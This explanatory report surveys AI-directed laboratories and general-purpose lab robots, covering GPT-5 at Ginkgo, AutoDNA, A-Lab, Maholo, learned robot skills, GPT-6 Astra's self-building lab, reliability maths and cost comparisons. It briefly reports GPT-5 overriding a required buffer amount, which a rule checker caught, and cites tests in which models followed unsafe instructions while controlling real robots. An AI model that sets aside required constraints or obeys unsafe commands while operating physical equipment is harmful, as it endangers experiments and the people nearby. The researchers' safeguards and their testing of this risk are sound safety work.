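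It isn't clear how much of the saving came from GPT-5. The bacterial extract and the DNA made up over 90% of the cost of the Stanford recipe, and people, not GPT-5, decided how much of each to use. They put 25% extract in the standard reaction instead of Stanford's 30%, and used about 40% less DNA. GPT-5 had to find other ingredients that worked with those amounts. People also improved the extract and redesigned the DNA partway through, just before a jump in performance. GPT-5 got internet access, better data and the Stanford paper at the same point, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. The comparison also relies on Stanford's published figures, not a side-by-side test of the two recipes.

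There are other reasons for caution. R&D World points out that Ginkgo sells the carts and the cloud laboratory used in the study. Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) noted in June that the paper hadn't been peer-reviewed. When the researchers tried one of the better recipes on 12 other proteins, it produced enough of only six to see on a standard gel.

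The laboratory also needed a lot of human help. In the first round, identical mixtures often gave results that varied by more than 40%. Staff diluted some ingredients so the machines could dispense them more accurately, changed others that were coming out of solution, and brought the typical variation down to 17%. They grew the bacteria, prepared the extract, loaded and unloaded the machines, and ordered ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for. They also ran the tests behind the $422 figure by hand, in small tubes.

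### How software operates the instruments

In Smith and colleagues' study, Ginkgo's staff wrote the machine instructions, and GPT-5 could only fill in which ingredients went where. A program then checked each design against rules, such as which volumes the dispensers could handle and whether an ingredient was in stock. Only two of 480 plates turned out to have a basic design flaw after the machines had run them. One was the plate of sugars, and in the other GPT-5 had tried to make room for extra ingredients by overriding the required amount of buffer.

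AutoDNA, built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives the AI more freedom. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its language-model agents, which plan an experiment, check the available chemicals, write the control code, run it and suggest improvements. One agent reads each instrument's manual and defines a few commands for it, with plain-language descriptions. A thermal cycler, which heats and cools small tubes, has two commands, one to set the temperature and one to start.

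With these descriptions, the agent wrote working code for a test for viral DNA, whereas without them it wrote only a vague outline. It added a command to close the tubes so that the liquid wouldn't evaporate. It also caught its own mistake of leaving out a transfer, which would have made the machines heat and measure empty wells. When another user's experiment was occupying the heater, the agent rewrote its code to use the thermal cycler instead.

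In its longest test, AutoDNA stored a 46-character sentence in 78 short strands of DNA and read it back correctly. That took 162.9 hours, 25 instruments and 9,365 machine steps, and people only had to top up the chemicals. The version published in *Nature* in November 2026 reports 11,382 machine operations. Wataru Nakamura notes in WirelessWire News that people still restock the supplies and maintain the equipment.

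A run of that length demands very reliable machines. If each of 9,365 steps had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of failing, and any failure ruined the run, only about 39% of runs would succeed:

(1 − 1/10,000)^9,365 ≈ 0.39

For 95% of runs to succeed, the failure rate would have to be about one step in 180,000. In practice, software can repeat some failed steps, and people can rescue a run that has stopped.

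Laboratories would also rather not write new software for every instrument they buy. SiLA 2, an open standard for laboratory equipment, partly solves this problem. An instrument that follows it lists its commands in a form other software can read, so a program can find out what the instrument does and how to operate it. SiLA 2 helps software control instruments, but it doesn't supply judgement. AutoLabs, from the US national laboratory PNNL, turns a researcher's goals into instructions for a laboratory robot and checks its own work. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that it still needs expert oversight.

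### What people decided in advance

"Autonomous" usually describes the choices made inside the cycle. In each of these systems, people set the limits on those choices and did the work outside the cycle.

| System | Goal people set | What the software could choose | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Match yeast enzymes to genes | Strains and nutrients in its stores | Adding supplies, removing waste, confirming results |
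| SAMPLE | An enzyme that survives heat | 1,352 combinations of prepared DNA | Designing and supplying the DNA pieces |
| A-Lab | 57 listed compounds | Ingredients that are stable in air, and heating temperatures | Restocking, clearing jams, rechecking X-ray data |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | Cheaper production of one protein | Amounts of the listed ingredients | Making the extract, loading, writing machine instructions |
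| AutoDNA | Each user's request | Procedures using the chemicals in stock | Restocking, maintenance |

AutoDNA made the most choices on its own. It was asked to improve a method of building DNA but wasn't given a list of things to vary. It compared two washing liquids, added a detergent and raised the concentrations of several ingredients. The share of strands that gained the next letter correctly at each step rose from 93% to 98%. Errors build up with each letter, so only about 56% of eight-letter strands come out right at 93% per letter, compared with 85% at 98%.

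Most of the manual work in the last column happens before or after a run. A technician who loads a machine in the evening doesn't have to stay with it overnight, so one person can keep several machines running.

### Whether fixed machines are enough

There is a good argument that research can manage with machines like these. Most procedures in chemistry and molecular biology consist of a few operations: measuring out, mixing, heating or cooling, separating, waiting and taking a reading. Companies already sell machines for each of these. If a step needs hands, a researcher can often replace it with one that doesn't, and technicians can do whatever is left.

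Several of these systems depend on such replacements. AutoDNA attaches its DNA to magnetic beads, so a magnet can hold the DNA in place while a pipette changes the liquid, and no filtering is needed. SAMPLE made its proteins in a cell-free mixture like Ginkgo's, which avoided growing bacteria and breaking them open. At A-Lab, one machine could be started only by pressing a button, so the researchers attached a fake finger to it for the robots to operate.

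Technicians may not cost much either. Smith and colleagues say chemicals and disposable parts, not staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in an autonomous laboratory. Ginkgo has a commercial interest in this claim, but if it's right, replacing the remaining staff with robots wouldn't save much money.

Changing an experiment to suit the machines can also change the result. Ginkgo's machines worked mainly with plates of 384 tiny wells. The recipe that cost $422 a gram made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in the hand-filled tubes but only 0.29 in the wells, probably because less oxygen reached the liquid. The ranking changed too. Of the six best recipes, the one that made the most protein in plates with 96 larger wells made the least in tubes. A laboratory that tested only in plates might have rejected the best recipe for tubes.

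Laboratory automation works best with liquids. The plates that hold them have a standard outline, about 128 by 86 millimetres, so an arm made by one company can put a plate into another company's instrument. The machines can use the same few movements for an enzyme test, a virus test or a drug screen.

Flow chemistry may need even less handling. Pumps push the ingredients through a narrow tube, where they mix and react, and a sensor measures what comes out. To run a new experiment, the software changes the pump speeds or the temperature, and nothing has to be picked up. NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (2026) describes a laboratory that can search hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions. In 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at the same university reported a system that changes the conditions continuously and measures as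 they change. It could take 20 readings in ten seconds, where an earlier version took one at the end. But solids can clog the tubes, and a reaction that takes a week would need a very slow flow or a very long tube.

Work with animals is hard to automate. Cameras and sensors can follow mice in their cages day and night, and machines can handle some very small animals. For example, engineers have built systems that draw zebrafish larvae through a tube, turn them to face a microscope and send them on. But mice struggle, and no two are the same shape. Injecting a mouse, operating on it or noticing that it looks ill usually takes a trained person.

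Machines do well in fieldwork when the same measurement is useful in many places. Around 4,000 Argo floats drift through the oceans, sink to about 2,000 metres and rise again every ten days, recording temperature and salinity on the way. They can't collect an odd-looking rock or follow an animal into a cave. A geologist in new terrain often doesn't know what she'll need to pick up, so nobody can build a machine for it in advance.

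Building new apparatus is probably the task least suited to laboratory automation, because automation is worthwhile for procedures that are repeated many times and a first prototype is built only once. 3D printers and computer-controlled cutters can make the parts, but someone still has to fit them together, route the cables, find leaks and realign mirrors. Automated laboratories need the same kind of work whenever they get a new instrument or an old one breaks. At A-Lab, a person had to notice the problem, build the finger and attach it to the machine before the robots could press the button on their own.

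## What general-purpose robots would add to a laboratory

A robot with a good enough hand could have pressed A-Lab's button without anyone making a fake finger. General-purpose robots are appealing because they could do jobs like this that nobody planned for. Their value depends on how often such jobs come up, and on whether a specialised machine or a person could do them more cheaply.

### From single-purpose machines to people

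The options for doing laboratory work run roughly from the least to the most adaptable:

| Option | New work it can take on | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Single-purpose machine, such as a centrifuge | New samples and settings | Does only one kind of operation |
| Fixed arm | Moving objects between nearby machines | Can't reach the next bench |
| Mobile arm | Using instruments around a room | Has only one hand |
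| Two-armed robot | Holding a tube while unscrewing its cap | Needs software to coordinate the arms |
| Humanoid | Climbing stairs and working in cramped spaces | On a flat laboratory floor, legs add little to wheels |
| Person | Almost any manual job | Needs training, pay and sleep |

*Heuristics for lab robotics, and where its future may go* (Mahajan, 2026) divides lab robots into boxes and arms. A liquid handler is a box. Someone has to program it for each task, but it can then repeat the task thousands of times.

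The best-known mobile arm is the robotic chemist that Benjamin Burger, Andrew Cooper and colleagues at the University of Liverpool described in 2020. The robot, an industrial arm on a wheeled base, searched for a mixture that uses light to produce hydrogen from water. It carried vials between stations that weighed out solids, added liquids, sealed the vials, shone light on them and measured the gas. It found its way with a laser scanner and touched a fixed cube at each station to work out its exact position.

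The robot did 688 experiments in eight days, working for 172 of the 192 hours. Software chose the experiments by varying ten quantities, and the best mixture was six times as active as the starting mixtures. The robot could use instruments around a room without a track or conveyor. But people had set up the stations and programmed its movements, so it couldn't switch to a different kind of chemistry by itself.

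A robot with two arms isn't necessarily general-purpose either. The Straits Times' *Unmanned Japan lab opens with robots at work as researchers push AI* reports that the Institute of Science Tokyo opened a laboratory in April 2026 with ten robots and no human staff. The robots include Maholo, a two-armed model that can transfer measured amounts of liquid, open the doors of temperature-controlled equipment and grow cells. The university wants about 2,000 robots by 2040 and expects them to do almost everything, from generating hypotheses to running the tests.

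According to Người Lao Động's *Nhật Bản đẩy mạnh AI, tự động hóa trong phòng thí nghiệm*, Keiichi Nakayama, who heads the centre, says that Maholo has existed for more than ten years but has so far only repeated tasks that people programmed. He wants to use AI to give it a brain, eyes and legs. He says the conveyor-style systems of the United States, Canada and China are fast at specialised experiments but much less flexible than Maholo.

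A programmed Maholo can still be very useful. In 2022 Genki Kanda and colleagues reported that one in Kobe had grown retinal cells under 143 conditions in 111 days, with software choosing the doses and timings. The best conditions raised the cells' pigment score, a sign of how well they had developed, by 88%. The work required precise, repeatable movements, but the robot didn't have to learn new ones.

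### How well robots learn laboratory tasks

A newer approach is to have robots learn their movements. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LabVLA* that most of these models learned from household and tabletop tasks, which rarely involve pipettes, centrifuges or transparent liquids. They therefore generated simulated demonstrations of laboratory work and trained their own model on them. They compared it with eight other models on six simulated tasks, with 120 attempts at each.

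| Task | LabVLA | Best of the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 100% | 99% |
| Carry a beaker | 86% | 90% |
| Put a beaker on a heater | 83% | 99% |
| Open a door | 65% | 65% |
| Pick up an object | 49% | 41% |
| Pour a liquid | 43% | 45% |

LabVLA had the best average, 71%, and did almost as well when the researchers changed the objects or their positions. Pouring was hard partly because the models got no feedback about the liquid's level.

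With better feedback, a robot can pour quite accurately. In *LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a real robot arm poured water, sugar solution and olive oil while a balance measured the amount. Software used the results of earlier pours to adjust how fast the wrist turned and how early it stopped. Of 43 test pours of 10 to 40 grams, 41 came within 0.2 grams of the target. But people had designed the pouring skill and the software only tuned it, so this is weak evidence that a robot could learn an unfamiliar task.

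Robot hands have difficulty attaching a disposable tip to a pipette, a task that is easy for a trained person. In *DexBioLab* (2026), a simulated hand succeeded in 2.7% to 20.7% of attempts, depending on the method. In *BioAgent* (2026), the best of four methods succeeded in 88% of 50 attempts, and the others in 20% to 46%. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison. Robots in another simulated test, *Pipette* (2026), also had trouble with small objects, precise placement and steady contact. A liquid handler avoids most of the difficulty because its tips stand in a rack at known positions, and it only has to press down.

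Some robots already use learned movements in complete experiments. In *Embodied Science Agents* (2026), Chen, Yu and colleagues used a two-armed robot on wheels to look for the best way to remove a dye from wastewater. One arm put a pH probe into the liquid while the other handled the electrode. An ordinary two-fingered gripper couldn't hold all the equipment securely, so the team made interchangeable attachments for tubes, glassware and electrodes. Where an instrument had no programming interface, software read its screen and operated the controls as a person would.

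The system completed 15 rounds in about 45 hours without human intervention. The share of light passing through the treated water rose from 82% to 99.7%, but most of the gain came in the last round, so the result needs repeating. Each round included 90 minutes of treatment, so about half of the total time went on chemistry that a more dexterous robot couldn't have sped up.

### How errors build up

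Small failure rates add up in short experiments too, not only over the thousands of steps in AutoDNA's longest test. If each of 100 steps works 99% of the time, the chance of getting through them all without a failure is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%

For a 95% chance of finishing, each step would have to work about 99.95% of the time.

The results in *BioAgent* show the effect over a much shorter sequence. Drawing liquid from a capped tube and putting everything back takes 11 of the skills it covers, leaving out the step of dispensing the liquid. The best method succeeded every time at seven of them. It managed 88% for attaching the tip, 84% for positioning the tube for recapping, 84% for tightening the cap and 92% for returning the tube. If the failures are independent, the whole sequence would work only 57% of the time:

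0.88 × 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.92 ≈ 0.57

Even the perfect scores are limited evidence of reliability, because a robot that fails one time in 20 would still have about an 8% chance of succeeding 50 times in a row. Researchers would need to see almost 6,000 attempts without a failure to be reasonably confident of a success rate of at least 99.95%.

Robots can correct some mistakes by trying again. Suppose each step works 99% of the time, and the robot detects nine out of ten failures and can repeat those steps. About 90% of 100-step runs would then succeed, compared with 37% without retries. Better sensors for detecting failures may therefore be as valuable as better hands. Retrying helps when a robot misses a tube, but it can't recover a sample that the robot has spilled.

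### A laboratory that develops its own skills

A flexible arm is of limited use if specialists have to spend weeks programming it for each new procedure. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Building Labs*, call laboratory flexibility "the bottleneck for scaling discovery". Their system, which they presented in November 2026, uses GPT-6 Astra to develop the missing skills. It works as follows:

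1. A researcher supplies a goal, photographs of the laboratory and details of the equipment.
2. The software builds a simulated copy of the laboratory, called a digital twin, and plans the robot's movements there.
3. The real robot tries the movements that need the most precision, using cameras and force sensors to correct them.
4. The software saves what works as a script, which can then run without the language model.

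The scripts were necessary because consulting the model at every step was too slow for the chemistry. Once written, a script does the same job as an engineer's program, so the system uses general intelligence mainly to produce ordinary laboratory automation. It consults the model again only when something unexpected happens.

In its main test, the system made quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow under ultraviolet light. It tried 48 combinations of ingredients and acidity. A liquid handler carried out 236 commands to mix them. An arm on a rail then took the plate of mixtures to a sealing machine and on to an instrument that measured the glow. People prepared the starting solutions by hand and approved the plan. The movements were similar to those in other automated laboratories, but the AI had worked out how to connect the machines.

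A harder test used an instrument designed for people to operate, which separates and measures the chemicals in a mixture. The robot had to release a spring-loaded catch, pull out a drawer and lower a plate into a holder with less than a millimetre to spare. The AI tried different methods and refined them based on the results. This is better evidence for the value of general-purpose robots, because the robot adapted to the instrument without anyone having to rebuild it.

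The system has also made a missing part, a holder for a device that stirs and illuminates vials. The AI designed the holder and made it on a 3D printer. An arm then lifted it off the printer and pressed it into place in the device. A person had to do the equivalent job for A-Lab's fake finger. But a plastic holder is much simpler than a new instrument, and people had already built the device it went into.

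People still had to help because some machines failed without reporting an error and the AI agents sometimes got stuck in disagreements that only a person could settle. An operator also had to help establish how deep a needle should go. The system has moved samples between rooms and floors only in simulation. Bai and colleagues also cite tests in which GPT-6 Astra and other models followed unsafe instructions while controlling real robots, so they limit the robots' speed and force independently of the model. They haven't yet measured how much engineering work the system saves, but want to do that next.

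### The case for general-purpose robots

The argument for generality has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers keep changing their procedures.
2. With specialised machines, each change takes engineering work.
3. Laboratories and their instruments are made for human hands.
4. So a robot that could use them as people do would save that work, and would let AI systems run many more kinds of experiment.

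Experiments do change, but most changes are to ingredients, amounts or timings, which don't require new movements. GPT-5 tested 36,000 mixtures at Ginkgo using the same machines to move the same kinds of plate, and the Liverpool robot repeated a small set of movements throughout its 688 experiments. A robot needs new movements when the technique changes, for example when a biologist switches from cultured cells to slices of tissue.

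The second premise is weakening as AI does more of the engineering. AutoDNA already writes control code from instrument manuals. Bai and colleagues also tried their system on an existing automated chemistry platform, where it built a digital twin and modelled 28 channels for liquids and gases in about 90 minutes. The AI that makes general-purpose robots practical also makes specialised machines easier to adapt. It can't redesign their hardware as quickly, though, and better software won't enable a liquid handler to open a drawer.

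Using a centrifuge illustrates the third premise. The tasks in *BioProVLA-Agent* (2026) include unlocking the lid, inserting a tube, closing the lid, taking the tube out, unscrewing its cap and pouring off the waste. People can do all of this easily by hand. But a laboratory can also buy a centrifuge with a motorised lid and use sealed plates instead of capped tubes. Similarly, people automated washing up by building a dishwasher and changing the kitchen cupboards to fit it, rather than by building a robot to stand at the sink.

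Rebuilding a room makes most sense for a new laboratory that will do similar work for years. It makes less sense when the room is full of expensive instruments that people also want to use, and it doesn't help with work in a rainforest or an operating theatre, or with handling a struggling mouse. The case for general-purpose robots is therefore strongest for varied work in places that nobody can redesign, and fairly weak for a laboratory that mostly mixes liquids.

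### What each option costs

One of Mahajan's rules of thumb is that most laboratory procedures can be automated but often aren't worth automating. Many experiments don't run often enough to recover the cost of setting up a specialised machine.

Suppose a specialised machine costs Fs to set up for a procedure and cs for each run, while a general-purpose robot costs Fg to set up and cg for each run. The specialised machine is cheaper when the number of runs exceeds:

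(Fs − Fg) / (cg − cs)

Suppose, for illustration, that the specialised machine costs $50,000 to set up and $1 a run, and the general-purpose robot costs $2,000 to set up and $9 a run, including a share of its purchase price. The specialised machine then costs $48,000 more to set up but $8 less a run, so it breaks even after 6,000 runs.

A person belongs in the comparison too. If it costs $200 to explain the procedure to a technician and $25 for each run, the totals are as follows (these figures are also only illustrative):

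| Number of runs | Technician | General-purpose robot | Specialised machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | **$1,450** | $2,450 | $50,050 |
| 1,000 | $25,200 | **$11,000** | $51,000 |
| 20,000 | $500,200 | $182,000 | **$70,000** |

With these numbers, the technician is cheapest for jobs of up to 112 runs, the robot from 113 to 6,000, and the specialised machine after that. Without the robot, a laboratory would use the technician for jobs of up to about 2,075 runs and the specialised machine for longer ones. General-purpose robots would therefore save the most money on work that is too repetitive for people but too varied to justify a specialised machine.

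The range depends heavily on the assumptions. If AI cut the cost of setting up the specialised machine to $10,000, the machine would be cheaper than the robot after only 1,000 runs. If the robot's cost per run fell to $3, the robot would remain cheaper until 24,000 runs.

Reliability matters as much as price. A robot that completes only 37% of its runs would cost $24 per successful run, almost as much as the technician, not counting the value of the ruined samples. A robot that stands idle for most of the week also costs more per run, because its purchase price is spread over fewer runs.

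### People as hands for AI

An AI system can also direct people. In most of the biology cases so far, AI proposed the drugs, genes or proteins and researchers did the bench work. A person can see that a tube has leaked, replace it and carry on, even if no one planned for a leak.

Good instructions don't replace manual skill. In a randomised trial published in 2026, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology procedures. Four of the 77 people who had help from language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had no such help (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show whether the models helped or hindered overall, but very few beginners could do the whole sequence, even with a model to answer their questions.

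The trial used models from mid-2025, and a newer one that could watch through a camera might teach better. But much of the skill is knowing how hard to press or when something looks wrong, which usually takes practice. An AI that relied on people for physical work would do best with trained technicians, who already have this skill and may need only a clear plan.

Technicians take months or years to train, and each one works perhaps 40 hours a week, while the Liverpool robot averaged more than 21 hours a day. Robots can also share skills, which may matter more in the long run. Once one robot has learned to open a drawer, engineers can copy the script to a thousand others, although Bai and colleagues warn that each laboratory would still have to check that it works there. If AI systems eventually design far more experiments than technicians can carry out, sharing skills could be the strongest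 economic reason to use general-purpose robots.

### Faster discovery and research without human labour

Fixed machines, technicians and better choices of experiment can make discovery much faster without general-purpose robots. Faster manual work, like faster thinking, would do little to speed up experiments that consist mostly of waiting. If a cell experiment takes one day of manual work and 14 days of growth, a robot that did the manual work instantly would shorten it by only about 7%. A robot would help much more with work like preparing tissue for a microscope, where people spend most of the time on delicate handling. Robots would also be more useful where technicians are scarce, because experiments would otherwise have to wait for someone to become free.

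Research with no human labour is a much harder goal, because machines would have to take over the restocking, cleaning and repairs that people still do in automated laboratories. These jobs are too irregular for fixed machines.

Repairs alone would soon bring an unattended laboratory to a halt. Imagine 50 machines that each break down once every 100 days on average. That is a breakdown every two days. If nobody fixed them, and breakdowns happened at random, the share still working after t days would be:

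e^(−t / 100)

Without repairs, about 37% of the machines would still be working after 100 days, and only 2.6%, or about one machine, after a year. Spare machines would delay the decline, but they would break down too. A general-purpose robot could replace a worn pump or a snapped belt if it could diagnose the fault and get the part, but the robots would also have to repair each other.

New research would also need new apparatus. The vial holder is an early example of a robot making and fitting a part, but a new microscope or particle detector has thousands of parts, many from specialised factories. A laboratory that buys its lenses, chemicals and computer chips still relies on the people who make and deliver them. Eliminating all human labour would mean automating much of the economy that supplies the laboratory, and few discoveries require nearly that much automation.

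Making laboratories partly self-building would be worthwhile in some places. Bai and colleagues think the case for self-building laboratories is strongest where engineers can't easily reach the equipment, such as remote field stations, contaminated sites and laboratories in space. A robot there would have to make repairs and improvise with whatever is on site, because sending a technician could take months or be too dangerous.
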